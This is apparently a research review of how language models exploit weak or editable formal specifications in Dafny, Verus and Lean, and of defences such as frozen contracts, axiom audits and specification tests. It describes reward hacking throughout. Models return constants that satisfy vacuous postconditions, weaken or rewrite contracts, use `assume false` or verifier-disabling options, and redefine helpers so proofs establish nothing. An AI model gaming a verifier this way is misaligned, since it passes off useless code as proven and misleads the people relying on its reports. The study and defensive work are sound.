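A sorting method with the body `r := []` passes all of these checks if its postcondition says only that the result is ordered. The method has no precondition, so the solver can't prove `false` at its start. A caller that sorts [2, 1] verifies. The proof uses both the postcondition and the assignment of the empty list, so both appear in the unsat core and neither looks unused.

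The coverage analysis also misses the weak postcondition when the body is correct. For `Abs` with the postcondition y ≥ 0, the proof needs `y := x` on one branch and `y := -x` on the other, so the analysis counts both assignments as covered. With an empty postcondition, the proof would use neither assignment, and Dafny's log would list both. Tomb and Joshi count a statement as covered if at least one change to it could make verification fail, and changing `y := x` to `y := -5` does that. But changing it to `y := x * x` gives the wrong answer for every x above 1, and the method still verifies.

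## Do models exploit weak specifications that they are given?

A contract can be consistent and still require almost nothing. The clearest test of how a language model handles such a contract is to fix the contract in advance and let the model write only the code and the proof, so that it can't get a useless program verified by editing the postcondition.

The most detailed experiment of this kind is in an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026). Tan trained a small language model on Dafny's verdicts, and its average score on unseen tasks rose from near zero to more than half of the maximum. Tan read some of the answers and found programs that met their contracts without doing their tasks.

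### Training on Dafny's verdicts

In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a task, a program scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the ones that scored well. Developers often score answers with a second model trained on human preferences, but Tan used the verifier, which needs no human labels.

Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model with about seven billion parameters, on APPS programming problems that Bursuc and colleagues had turned into Dafny for their vericoding benchmark, which Tan co-authored. Tan used 618 tasks for training and held out 265 for evaluation. The total, 883, is also the number of Dafny tasks the benchmark had from APPS before quality checks reduced them to 677, so the training run probably included tasks that the published benchmark experiments left out.

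Each prompt contained an English description of the problem, the contract, any functions that the contract used, and a method with an empty body. The scoring program first compiled the answer with verification switched off, then ran the verifier:

- 1 if the program compiled, verified and passed a check for cheating;
- 0.1 if it compiled and passed the cheating check but did not verify;
- 0 otherwise.

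The cheating check compared the `requires` and `ensures` clauses with the originals and searched for `assume false` and `{:verify false}`, which turns off the verifier. The 0.1 gave the model something to learn from while few of its answers passed verification.

Before training, the mean reward on the held-out tasks was 0.022. It peaked at 0.581 after 430 training steps, then fell to 0.539 by step 500, while the reward on the training tasks reached 0.752. Tan interprets the gap between the training and held-out rewards as a sign of overfitting. The run made roughly 200,000 calls to the verifier.

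The thesis's abstract describes the rise as "verified reward from 2.2% to 58.1%", but the mean reward also includes partial credit. If v is the share of answers that verify and b the share that only compile, the mean is v + 0.1b. Since v + b can't exceed 1, a mean of 0.581 implies that between 53.4% and 58.1% of answers verified, so partial credit makes little difference at the peak. It matters more at the start, where 0.022 could mean that 2.2% of answers verified, or that 22% compiled and none verified.

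### What the trained model wrote

Tan inspected the answers that the training software logged at each evaluation for five held-out tasks. One task, Cowbell Packing, had a precondition that the input be valid and a single postcondition, `result >= 0`. The body `result := 0;` verifies, so returning a constant is enough for what was meant to be a packing problem, as it was for absolute value. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) report the same postcondition and constant answer in their own system, where a model also writes the contract.

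In the second case, a task about the area of a farm, the contract contained the solution. In simplified form, with other names:

```
function FarmArea(m: int, n: int): int
{
  m * n - m - n + 1
}

method Area(m: int, n: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures r == FarmArea(m, n)
{
  r := FarmArea(m, n);
}
```

`FarmArea` is an ordinary function, not a ghost function, so the program can call it. Tan also found contracts in which a predicate contained the answer, so the program only had to test the predicate.

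Tan calls both cases specification hacking, but the cowbell program is more harmful because it is wrong for almost any real input. The farm program, a case of leakage, returns the right area if the formula is right, and a programmer who solved the problem independently would have written much the same line.

Tan describes a third, weaker pattern, in which the model settled on Dafny templates that compiled but did not verify, and collected the 0.1.

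During training, the logged answers also soon became very short, often a single assignment or a call to an existing function, and the answers to each task became nearly identical from one evaluation to the next. The model had not trained on these five tasks, so it can't have memorised their answers. It must have learned something that applies to new contracts, such as how to write valid Dafny or easy ways to meet a postcondition.

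### How one passing constant spreads

Tan's training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the answers to one prompt with each other. For every prompt the model writes eight answers, and answer i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here rᵢ is the answer's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

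Suppose that seven answers to the cowbell task attempt a real packing algorithm and fail to compile, while the eighth returns 0. The eighth gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. The normalized reward is (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ +2.65 for the constant answer and (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38 for each of the others. Training therefore pushes the model towards the constant and slightly away from every attempt at the real task.

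The same formula gives the other cases in the table.

| Rewards in a group of eight | Advantage of the higher-scoring answers | Advantage of the lower-scoring answers |
|---|---|---|
| One answer verifies, seven score 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| One answer only compiles, seven score 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Four answers verify, four score 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Seven answers verify, one only compiles | +0.38 | −2.65 |
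| All eight verify | 0 | none |

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size between rewards of 1 and 0.1. If no answer in a group verifies, an empty template that compiles is reinforced as strongly as a full proof would have been. This may explain why the model drifted towards templates.

In the fourth row, the constant has become common, and seven of the eight answers return 0. The eighth is a serious attempt that compiles but has an incomplete proof, and it gets −2.65, the largest penalty in the table. When all eight answers return 0, every advantage is zero, and training on this task no longer changes the model.

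Weak contracts also tend to dominate the early part of training. A group in which all eight answers score the same teaches nothing. Tan notes that if each answer succeeds with probability p, and the reward is all or nothing, a group of K answers contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ

Suppose one answer in ten meets a weak contract by luck, while one in a thousand meets a demanding one. With K = 8, the weak contract produces a useful group 57% of the time and the demanding one 0.8% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, but a model that can barely write Dafny will learn first from the contracts that are easiest to satisfy.

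GRPO slows this process by limiting each update. In Tan's settings, an answer gained nothing further once its text was 1.28 times as likely as before, so a constant needs repeated updates to take over. But Tan switched off the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model, so nothing in the reward preserved the habits the model had learned from human code.

### Removing the weak contracts

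Tan responded by filtering the vericoding benchmark's 2,334 Dafny tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each task from 0 to 3 on how faithfully the contract captured the English description, how much of the solution the contract leaked, and how difficult the task was. Tan kept tasks that scored at least 2 for faithfulness and at least 1 for difficulty, and allowed a little leakage. This left 1,149 tasks, 919 for training and 230 for evaluation.

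The filter removed the largest share of tasks from APPS, the source used in the first run. It kept 196 of the 677 APPS tasks (29%), compared with 58% of the tasks from all other sources. A language model had written the APPS contracts from English descriptions, and many were evidently unsuitable for this purpose. But the 71% that Tan removed is not an estimate of how many were too weak, because the filter also removed faithful contracts for very easy tasks.

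A new training run on the filtered tasks, again with a 7-billion-parameter model, scored far lower. The last column of the table uses the same arithmetic as before, assuming the second run was scored the same way as the first.

| Run | Point in training | Mean held-out reward | Share of answers that verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Before training | 0.022 | 0 to 2.2% |
| First | Best (step 430) | 0.581 | 53.4 to 58.1% |
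| First | Final (step 500) | 0.539 | 48.8 to 53.9% |
| Filtered | Before training | 0.003 | 0 to 0.3% |
| Filtered | Best (step 120) | 0.247 | 16.3 to 24.7% |
| Filtered | Final (step 150) | 0.097 | 0 to 9.7% |

The abstract reports the final score of 0.097 as a "verified pass rate" of 9.7%, but 9.7% is only the upper limit on that rate, because a model whose answers almost all compiled but never verified would have received the same score.

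Tan interprets the lower rewards as a more accurate signal that is also harder to learn from. The signal does seem more accurate, since few of the remaining tasks can have been as easy to satisfy as Cowbell Packing. The run's collapse from 0.247 to 0.097 fits the claim that the signal is harder to learn from. The reward on the training tasks fell at the same time, so the collapse was not due to overfitting.

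In a third run, Tan used a larger model, with about 30 billion parameters, and allowed it up to four attempts per task, showing it Dafny's error messages after each failure. The reward for cheating was −0.5, compared with 0 in the first run. The share of held-out tasks the model solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% before training to 31.1% after. So a model can still improve on verifier reward after the worst contracts are removed. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the error messages, because the model, the number of attempts and the reward also changed.

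Tan concludes that "the data distribution is part of the reward function", because choosing the tasks also means choosing the contracts that determine what earns a reward. Huang and colleagues, who train models to write specifications, change the reward directly, giving 0 to trivial specifications such as `ensures true`.

### How much of the reward came from weak contracts?

The thesis doesn't support attributing the difference between the first and second runs, which ended at roughly 0.54 and 0.10, to specification hacking.

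One reason is that the two runs had different held-out tasks. All 265 in the first came from APPS, but only 41 of the 230 in the second did. The filter was also designed to remove easy tasks, so even a model with no inclination to exploit anything would have scored lower.

The answer format also changed, from ordinary Dafny in the first run to code split across separate JSON fields in the second. At the start of the third run, about 70% of the larger model's attempts failed because the JSON was invalid. The smaller model may well have lost reward for the same reason.

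The direct evidence for hacking comes from a reading of five of the 265 tasks, which Tan fairly calls "diagnostic rather than exhaustive". The reading shows that the data contained exploitable contracts and that the trained model found useless answers to some of them. Five tasks are too few to show what share of the verified programs were useless in this way, and Tan gives no count for the whole set.

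The shrinking answers are weaker evidence of exploitation than they seem, because answers also became shorter in the third run, which used filtered tasks. They fell from about 220 tokens per attempt to under 130 (a token is a word or part of a word). After a failed first attempt, more than half of the training episodes ended in empty or nearly empty edits. A model can therefore start giving very short answers even when no weak contract rewards them.

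A comparison with larger models gives some independent reason for suspicion. In the vericoding benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 40.8% of the Dafny tasks from APPS and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 36.9%, with five attempts at each task. Tan's much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, verified at least 53% at its best, with one attempt. Training on similar tasks surely helped, and the two sets of tasks were not identical, but it would still be surprising if the model had overtaken both Gemini models by learning to write correct packing algorithms with proofs. The comparison doesn't show what share of the answers are useless, but APPS comes with test cases, so someone could estimate that share by running the verified programs on them and counting the failures.

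### Weak contracts in the vericoding benchmark

Bursuc and colleagues gave the off-the-shelf models in their vericoding benchmark no such extra training. They read five randomly chosen successful answers for each language and each source of tasks. Roughly 9% of the contracts were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language.

The sample had five answers from each of eight sources in each of three languages, or about 120 in total, so 9% is about eleven answers. If this were a simple random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 16%. But five answers from a source with 62 tasks counted as much as five from a source with over 600, so the 9% doesn't estimate the rate across the whole benchmark. It also covers only tasks that a model solved, and weak contracts should be more common among those than among all tasks because they are easier to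 satisfy.

The problems differed by language. Many Verus contracts had become weak in translation, while some Lean contracts had been weak in the original source. In Dafny, the inspectors found nothing wrong with the models' behaviour apart from some redundant lemmas, and described the models as "correctly giving trivial solutions when the specs were weak".

Audits that count contracts instead of successful answers give similar rates. Sosso and colleagues classed 17 of CLEVER's reference specifications as probably too weak. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) later listed 16 underspecified postconditions in CLEVER, about 10% of its 161 tasks. In a separate comparison, the same paper found 16 of 188 reference specifications (8.5%) at fault, though that figure covers any conflict with the intended meaning.

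The benchmark includes 4,006 Lean tasks from FVAPPS, a collection that Bursuc and colleagues report separately because its contracts are weaker and allow more trivial solutions. GPT-5 solved 38.0% of them, against 17.9% of the other 2,361 Lean tasks. The gap suggests how much weak contracts can raise a score, but the comparison is rough because the other tasks come from eight sources and may also differ from FVAPPS in difficulty.

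### Exploitation or obedience?

The vericoding paper describes the same behaviour in two ways. The main text says that models "correctly" gave trivial solutions to weak contracts. An appendix shows a Lean task from CLEVER whose contract for sorting a list and removing duplicates is faulty, because an empty list satisfies it. A model returned the empty list and proved it correct, and the caption calls this an example of "exploiting" an incomplete specification.

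There is a strong case that the models were following instructions in this benchmark. The prompts did not describe the task in English, the function was named `implementation`, and the researchers withheld the unit tests. For Dafny, they prompted the model to satisfy all the `requires` and `ensures` clauses, which a function that returns a constant can do if the contract is weak. Bursuc and colleagues make the same argument, writing that the problematic contracts are still valid tasks, only different from the intended ones.

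The model broke no instruction, but it failed to guess what the Lean contract was for. Sorting the input and removing duplicates satisfies the contract, as does any ordered selection from the input without repeats, and the model chose an answer that no user would want. A sceptic could reasonably criticise it as a colleague, since an experienced programmer would have guessed the intent.

Tan's experiment is different because the prompt included a description. The description indicated that the cowbell task was about packing, but the model's answer did not reflect this. If exploitation means satisfying a contract's literal terms but not the purpose that the model could read in the prompt, then returning 0 qualifies. Exploitation in this sense does not require intent, just as a synthesis tool needs no intent to build a controller that never grants a request.

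Even so, the word "exploit" suggests that the model had a better option. Before training, almost none of its answers verified, and it may have been unable to write a packing algorithm that Dafny would accept. The real program requires more proof than the constant, since Dafny also checks that loops terminate and that list positions are valid. A more informative experiment would compare what a model writes when asked only for a working program with what it writes when judged only on whether the program verifies. If it writes the algorithm in the first case and the constant in the second, inability can't be the explanation.

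Bursuc and colleagues tested whether descriptions help by adding them to the prompts for one source, Ye and colleagues' benchmark. They found no significant improvement, and GPT-5's success rate on the Dafny version fell from 76.4% to 68.8%. But a pass rate counts trivial and intended answers alike, so we can't tell from these results whether a description changes which kind a model writes.

Tan's thesis defines a "hack rate" as the share of verified programs that changed the contract or used a forbidden command. The cowbell program did neither, so it counts as a strict success, although Tan presents it as a leading example of specification hacking. The hack rate therefore misses programs that exploit a weak contract without changing it or using a forbidden command.

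For training, the label matters less than what the model learns from the reward. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) trained a model on logic puzzles and found that an imperfect verifier led it to list the answer for each example instead of finding the rule, while a stricter verifier did not. Tan's verifier reward likewise gave the model no reason to use the English description, however well the model could have understood it.

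A third possible response to a weak contract is to point out that it is weak. The Dafny prompt in the vericoding benchmark required the whole reply to be a list of code fragments, with no explanations or commentary, so a model that noticed the weakness could have mentioned it only in a code comment.

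## What happens when the model writes or can change the specification?

With a fixed contract, a model can exploit only the weaknesses that happen to be there. A model that also writes the contract can make any task easy by asking for less of the program. Suppose every program that meets contract S also meets a weaker contract S′. Then, for a given model's programs,

P(program meets S′) ≥ P(program meets S)

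A reward for passing the verifier therefore never favours the stricter contract, and the cheapest contract of all is `ensures true`.

*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), a benchmark for this setting, describes the task as two steps. The model reads a requirement r and a function signature h, writes a specification s, and then writes code c for that specification:

s = F_spec(r, h)
c = F_code(r, h, s)

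The verifier checks only whether the code satisfies the specification. If the model misreads the requirements, it can make the same mistake in both, and the code will still match the specification. The benchmark therefore also checks the specification against a curated list of obligations and hides its reference specification from the model.

Vacuous specifications become a greater risk when accepted programs are used as training data for the next round. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) describes a training method in which one step proposes specifications, another tries to satisfy them, and the verifier's verdicts improve the solver and inform the next proposals. The verdicts show that programs meet their specifications, but not that the specifications are meaningful. Selecting for challenging problems gives some protection against empty specifications, because a solver satisfies them every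 time, but keeping every program that passes gives no protection.

### Translating Dafny into Verus

Probably the first clear demonstration came in December 2024, in *AlphaVerus*. Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) wanted a language model to write verified Rust code, but Verus, a verifier for Rust, had fewer than ten public repositories to learn from. Dafny is older and has more code, so they had the openly available model Llama 3.1 70B translate verified Dafny programs from the DafnyBench collection into Verus. They began with 782 programs and dropped those that Dafny verifies without proof annotations, which left 562.

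Each round of the system works as follows:

1. The model writes 256 candidate translations of each Dafny program, including the contract, the code and the proof. Its prompt contains a few examples of earlier translations.
2. If no candidate verifies, the system shows the model its own attempts with Verus's error messages and asks for repairs, spending most of its effort on the versions closest to passing.
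3. Filters discard verified candidates that look trivial or unfaithful to the source.
4. The surviving translations join the pool of examples for the next round.

The model learned only from the examples in its prompts, and its weights did not change. The system draws these examples at random from a pool, so one bad translation can appear in the prompts for many other programs.

The repair prompt forbids changes to contracts, except that the model may add a reasonable limit on the inputs when the translated code could overflow. Even a faithful translation may overflow, because Rust's integers have an upper limit and Dafny's do not. The exception is hard to avoid, but it lets the model weaken the contract by strengthening a precondition. A later prompt gives Fibonacci numbers as an example, where a limit of n ≤ 47 is acceptable and n ≤ 5 is not. The 47th Fibonacci number is the largest that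 fits in an unsigned 32-bit integer, so a limit of 47 excludes only inputs on which a 32-bit program would fail anyway.

### Rules, comparison and an exploit model

The first filter is a set of handwritten rules that search the text for trivial preconditions and for the few Verus features that make the verifier accept code without a proof.

The second filter uses the model to check whether the translation and its source program have the same preconditions and postconditions, ignoring minor differences such as bounds that prevent overflow. The system runs this check 32 times and discards the translation if enough of the answers are negative.

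The third filter is an exploit model. The same Llama model receives a contract and a prompt asking for a trivial program that satisfies it, usually one to five lines long and often returning a constant. It makes 32 attempts, and if any passes Verus, the system discards the translation. One example in the prompt is a function that should calculate a power of two but has the postcondition `result == result`. The system adds successful attacks to a separate pool, which gives the exploit model more examples to draw on in each round.

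A successful attack is strong evidence that the contract is too weak, because Verus has proved that the trivial program satisfies it. A trivial program could be the right answer to an easy task, but Aggarwal and colleagues had already removed the source programs that needed no proof annotations. If returning a constant satisfies a translated contract, the translation has therefore probably lost part of the original specification. Their example is array tasks whose translated contracts leave out the length of the result, so an empty array passes. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the contract is adequate.

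The system kept 247 translations, covering 44% of the source programs, and collected 579 pairs of a contract and a program that exploited it. Several of these pairs may come from the same source program.

The examples also helped Llama with contracts written by people, which it could not weaken to raise its score. On 85 functions from HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it solved 11.8% with an ordinary prompt, 27.1% with examples from the pool, and 32.9% with the repair search as well.

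Even so, the filters let through at least one plainly wrong translation, or so it seems from the paper's appendix, which presents it as an example of the system's work. The Dafny source defines a sequence that starts at 0. At step n, the next value is the previous value minus n if the previous value is greater than n, and otherwise the previous value plus n. The sequence runs 0, 1, 3, 6, 2. The Verus translation has a different postcondition:

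r = n(n + 1)/2

The source and the translation agree up to n = 3, where both give 6. At n = 4 the source gives 2 and the translation gives 10. The new contract describes a different function, but it is not weak, because it allows exactly one output for each input. No constant would satisfy it. The comparison filter should have caught the difference.

### What spread when the filters were off

To test whether the filters mattered, Aggarwal and colleagues ran the system without them on 100 programs from DafnyBench. Many translations verified. At first only one contained an assumption that made its proof worthless, but that translation entered the pool and appeared as an example in later prompts. Soon the model was using the same trick in all its programs, and the number of correct translations levelled off.

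After the researchers blocked the assumption, the model began to write trivial specifications and found a rarely used debugging option that permits infinite loops. Some translations also left small gaps in otherwise sensible contracts. The assumption and the debugging option both bypass the verifier, and a list of rules can block such bypasses once somebody has seen them. No such list covers the trivial specifications, because they use only ordinary Verus.

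A simplified calculation shows why one bad example can take over. Let q be the share of degenerate examples in the pool, and suppose that the model imitates them with probability q. Degenerate candidates always verify, and honest ones verify with probability p. If the accepted candidates replace the pool, the odds of a degenerate example change in each round from

q / (1 − q)  to  (q / (1 − q)) × (1 / p)

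With p = ¼, the odds of a bad example quadruple each round. A pool that starts with 1% bad examples has about 4% after one round, 14% after two, 39% after three and 72% after four.

Now add a filter that catches a fraction f of the degenerate candidates and never discards an honest one. The multiplier becomes (1 − f)/p, so the bad share shrinks only if

f > 1 − p

If honest attempts succeed a quarter of the time (p = ¼), the filter has to catch more than three quarters of the trivial specifications. A filter that catches 70% only slows their takeover. Harder tasks need better filters because honest attempts succeed less often. The real system differs in several ways, such as keeping old examples, but the calculation suggests that a filter good enough for easy programs may fail on difficult ones.

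The same drift appears when training changes the model's weights. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026), which trains models to write Verus proofs, finds that smaller models are particularly prone to cheating and warns that without filtering, a model will "cheat more and more" as training continues.

### An audit of the filtered translations

In *EXVERUS*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) re-examined Dafny2Verus, Aggarwal and colleagues' translation of DafnyBench programs, as a source of test tasks for a method of repairing Verus proofs. These tasks had already been through a pipeline designed to remove trivial specifications.

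Many programs still showed signs of reward hacking, in the form of tautological preconditions and postconditions. Yang and colleagues asked a language model whether each specification made its program trivial. They repeated the question five times with slightly different wording, and filtering by the majority verdict left 67 tasks.

They report how many tasks survived the filtering, but not how many they started with. If they began with all 247 published translations, they kept 27%. That figure depends on this assumption, so it would be unwise to quote it as a measured rate of defective specifications.

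The description of the defects also has a problem. A tautological postcondition makes a program trivial to verify, but a tautological precondition does not, because it excludes no inputs. The paper's introductory example has a harmless one, `requires n >= 0` for a number whose type already rules out negative values. Some of the tasks that the model judge rejected may therefore have had redundant specifications rather than weak ones, and Yang and colleagues do not report checking the judge's verdicts against human ones.

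I still think the audit is good evidence that the earlier filters let bad specifications through, because tautological postconditions are the kind of flaw an exploit model should find.

The 67 survivors were also easy for current models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, all three repair methods solved 95.5% of them, while the best method solved 41.2% of the HumanEval tasks. Either simple source programs or remaining weak contracts could explain the difference.

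### Putting the specification out of reach

Filters are meant to catch a bad specification after the model has written it. If a trusted specification already exists, it is safer to prevent the model from changing it.

*Vero*, from August 2026, does this for whole repositories. The benchmark contains 43 Lean projects adapted from real software in Python, Dafny, Verus and Coq (another proof assistant), with 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications to prove. An agent can edit anything in its full copy of the repository, but the grader takes only the text between certain markers and inserts it into a fresh copy of the original. This discards any other changes, such as a weakened specification, a redefined helper function or a deleted theorem, so the grader doesn't need to detect them.

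When a model returns a whole file, the grader can instead compare its specifications with the originals. In *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, changing the given specification was the most common form of cheating. In one case the model turned every postcondition into a precondition, so the program could assume what it was supposed to prove. The paper's checker parses the original and returned programs, computes a fingerprint of each function's specification, and rejects the answer if the fingerprints differ.

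A small change to a specification can matter as much as a large one. *LiveFMBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing specifications, describes a program with an assertion that every element of an array is zero. The model returned an assertion that also allowed the value 1, and the verifier accepted it. A search for forbidden commands would not catch this change. Comparing the returned specification with the original would, but the comparison has to include helper definitions, because changing a function that a postcondition uses can change what the postcondition means without changing its wording.

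In training, the reward has to reflect these checks, and Tan's later penalty of −0.5 for cheating can teach a model more than a reward of 0. For example, in a group of eight answers, seven might fail without cheating and get 0 while the eighth edits the contract. If the edit also gets 0, all eight are tied and the model learns nothing from them. If the edit gets −0.5, its advantage is −2.65 and the other seven each get +0.38.

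*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) computes the reward from "state the model cannot fabricate", so a model gains nothing by claiming success. It also lets the model run the integrity audit on its own work before submitting it, which seems sensible because the audit can reveal rules that an honest model broke by accident.

### Auditing what a proof assumes

An unchanged specification doesn't help if the proof rests on a made-up assumption. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and *Vero* accepts only the three standard axioms of Lean's logic and any that a curator has approved for a particular project. It treats a proof with the placeholder `sorry` as missing and fails a proof that depends on any other axiom.

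This check rejected 368 of the 21,640 results that *Vero* collected from four agent configurations in two modes, or about 1.7%. Most of the rejected proofs were not attempts to prove something false. The most common pattern was using a Lean command that decides a finite question by running compiled code, which requires trusting the compiler as well as Lean's small proof-checking kernel. In one project, GPT-5.5 used it to show that each of 58 characters is unchanged after a round trip through a lookup table. The claim is true, and the command is legitimate Lean. There is good reason for the benchmark to require a stricter standard of proof, but the 368 rejections are not a count of deceptions. Penalizing all such proofs as cheating during training would also penalize some honest work.

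An agent can also change what a frozen specification means without touching its text. If the specification uses "less than or equal to" and the agent adds its own definition of that relation, Lean may apply the new definition to the frozen specification. *Vero* therefore screens the definitions that agents add. Its rules flag definitions that ignore their inputs or override standard ones. The grader rejects any definition that does both, and a language model judges the less obvious cases.

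During development, in a project on shortest paths, the agent submitted a function defined in Lean's logic as the answer that satisfies the specification, and attached a separate algorithm to run in its place. The proofs were therefore true by definition and established nothing about the code that would run. That code's output matched the reference on all 20,440 generated graphs, so testing would not have exposed the problem. A stronger specification would not have helped either, because the function in the proof would have satisfied that too. The grader now forbids this mechanism in implementation files and fails every specification in a run that uses it.

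In Verus, researchers can count the statements that a proof takes on trust. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (September 2026), Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut worked with Claude on the specification and proof of a doubly linked list, in which each element points to both of its neighbours. The first version contained 75 `assume` statements. They reduced the number to 11 over four phases, mainly by adding lemmas and recording facts that the solver would otherwise lose between steps.

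They then wrote a reusable set of instructions for agents. Each clause of the contract must correspond to a requirement in an informal description of the list, and the agent must never weaken the contract to hide a fault in the code. If the code is wrong, the agent should report the violated requirement with a counterexample. The runs with these instructions varied a great deal:

| List implementation | Model | `assume` statements | Axioms | Lines of code |
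|---|---|---|---|---|
| Array-based | Codex 5.2 High | 46 | 0 | 612 |
| Array-based | Claude 4.6 High | 18 | 1 | 1,122 |
| Array-based | Claude 4.8 Max | 0 | 0 | 1,539 |
| Array-based, prompt asks for a full proof | Claude 4.8 Max | 0 | 0 | 2,259 |
| Rust standard library | Claude 4.6 High | 0 | 8 | 485 |
| SlotMap | Claude 4.6 High | 0 | 8 | 762 |

Counting `assume` statements is not enough, because the last two rows have none but each relies on eight unproved axioms. Since each row is a single run and the models differ, the table can't show how much the instructions helped.

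The number of `assume` statements also depends on how much the contract claims. Antoneac and colleagues' first handwritten version had only 9, far fewer than Claude's initial 75, but they had deliberately made its contracts weak. An agent under pressure to reduce assumptions could do the same by dropping claims it can't prove. The count is therefore a useful measure of progress only while the specification stays fixed. Unlike *Vero*'s grader, written instructions don't enforce anything, so somebody still has to check whether the agent followed them.

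### A frozen weak specification is still weak

Freezing a specification prevents changes to it but doesn't fix one that is already weak. The contract in Tan's cowbell task was protected, and the program that returned 0 did not change it.

*Vero* has a subtler example in a project that includes the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the cheapest way to assign workers to jobs. The reference version has 409 lines, and it is difficult to prove that its result is optimal. When agents had to verify that version, every configuration proved exactly 12 of the 19 specifications. When they could write their own code, three of the four configurations wrote a 164-line program that tries every possible assignment, and proved all 19. The program is correct, but for 20 workers it would have to try about 2.4 billion billion assignments. The specifications do not mention running time, so the agents could give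 up efficiency and still satisfy them.

*Vero* checked for faulty specifications by letting agents submit formal proofs that the reference code violates a specification, that no implementation can satisfy it, or that several specifications conflict. Agents found 38 defective specifications in 9 of the 43 projects this way. In one project, human reviewers had missed a conflict between a specification that required a decoder to accept "=" as padding and another that required the decoder to reject it.

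All three kinds of proof expose specifications that are too strong or require the wrong behavior. None can show that a specification is too weak, because the reference code also satisfies weak specifications. *Vero* acknowledges that its audit cannot ensure that specifications are complete, and relies on manual review to check completeness.

Even a correct repair can weaken a specification. Three specifications stated that combining two strings of bits preserves the length of the first, which is false when the second is shorter. The curators correctly added a precondition that the lengths be equal, but an agent allowed to make such repairs could also add preconditions just for convenience. The curators reviewed every case by hand. Their first repair to a related group of four specifications was wrong, and a second agent's audit exposed the mistake.

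Someone also has to write the specification before it can be frozen. For *Vero*, this took several hours to a few days of human work per project, plus about $60 of model usage. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tested letting the model write the specification instead, on real software issues. Agents without a specification resolved 85.0% of the issues. Asking them to write a specification first and verify their code against it did not help. Given a correct specification, they resolved 96.2% with Nagini, a verifier for Python, 95.2% with Lean and 94.0% with Velvet, a third verification tool. Part of the gain came from learning which functions to change, but a correct specification still added 6.9 percentage points more than that information alone. An agent that writes its own specification has no more information about the issue than before, so if it has misunderstood the problem, the proof will only show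 that the code matches its misunderstanding.

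## How can tests show that a specification is too weak?

To expose a weak contract, such as the sorting contract that accepts an empty list, an engineer needs examples of outputs the contract should reject.

An ordinary test runs a program on an input and checks the output. A test of a specification doesn't need a program. The tester picks an input x and an output y and checks whether

Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, y)

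is true for that pair. For absolute value, the pair (−3, 3) is right, so the contract should admit it, and the pair (−3, 5) is wrong, so the contract should reject it. The postcondition y ≥ 0 admits both and is therefore too weak. A contract that rejected (−3, 3) would be too strong.

A single wrong input-output pair that the contract accepts proves that it is too weak. For example, the contract y ≥ 0 accepts a program that wrongly returns 5 for −3 and is right everywhere else. If the contract rejects every wrong pair in a test set, that is evidence that it is strong enough but not proof, because it may accept a wrong pair that nobody tried.

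### The share of wrong outputs rejected

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, used this idea to score 153 Dafny contracts for simple programming tasks. GPT-4 wrote many of the contracts, and the people who collected them had labelled each one by hand as wrong, weak or strong.

Earlier researchers had tested postconditions by running them on the outputs of faulty programs, which works only if a computer can evaluate every clause. Lahiri used the verifier instead. A script replaces the body of the method with statements that fix the input at i and the output at o, and Dafny then tries to prove

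{true} x := i; y := o {Post(x, y)}

The proof should succeed for a right output and fail for a wrong one. The first measure is whether the contract admits every right pair in the tests. The second is

score = wrong pairs rejected / all wrong pairs

so `ensures true` scores 0. The script makes up to five wrong outputs from each right one. It flips a Boolean, adds or subtracts a random number from 1 to 10, changes or appends a character, or drops or inserts an array element.

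GPT-4 wrote a contract for a program that finds the elements two arrays share. The contract required every element of the result to occur in both arrays and forbade repeats, but it did not require the result to contain every shared element. For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the correct result is [4, 5]. The contract rejects [6] but accepts the incomplete results [4] and [5]. It also accepts an empty result, so a program that always returns one would verify. The contract scored 0.6, although the human label was "strong". The fix is to require that an element be in the result exactly when it occurs in both arrays.

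The script could handle 64 of the 153 contracts. With a few exceptions, those labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it. Lahiri found at least two more contracts with labels that overstated their strength. One was for a function that should return the largest difference between any two elements of a list, but it only required the result to be no smaller than any difference, so a sufficiently large number would satisfy it.

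A failed proof doesn't guarantee that the contract rejects the pair, because Dafny can fail to prove true statements. Lahiri therefore tests wrong outputs only after Dafny has proved that the contract admits the right ones. The two proofs differ in a single value, so if one succeeds and the other fails, the likely reason is that the wrong output breaks the contract. Lahiri presents this as a conjecture, and it seems reasonable for simple tasks like these.

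### Wrong outputs made from the program itself

In SpecRL, Huang and colleagues turned a score of this kind into a training reward. Their model receives a finished Dafny program without its contract and proof annotations, and has to write both. The program already exists, so it can supply the right outputs:

1. A language model proposes inputs, including unusual ones such as an empty array.
2. Dafny runs the program on each input and records the output.
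3. A language model proposes wrong outputs for the same inputs, chosen to get past a careless contract.

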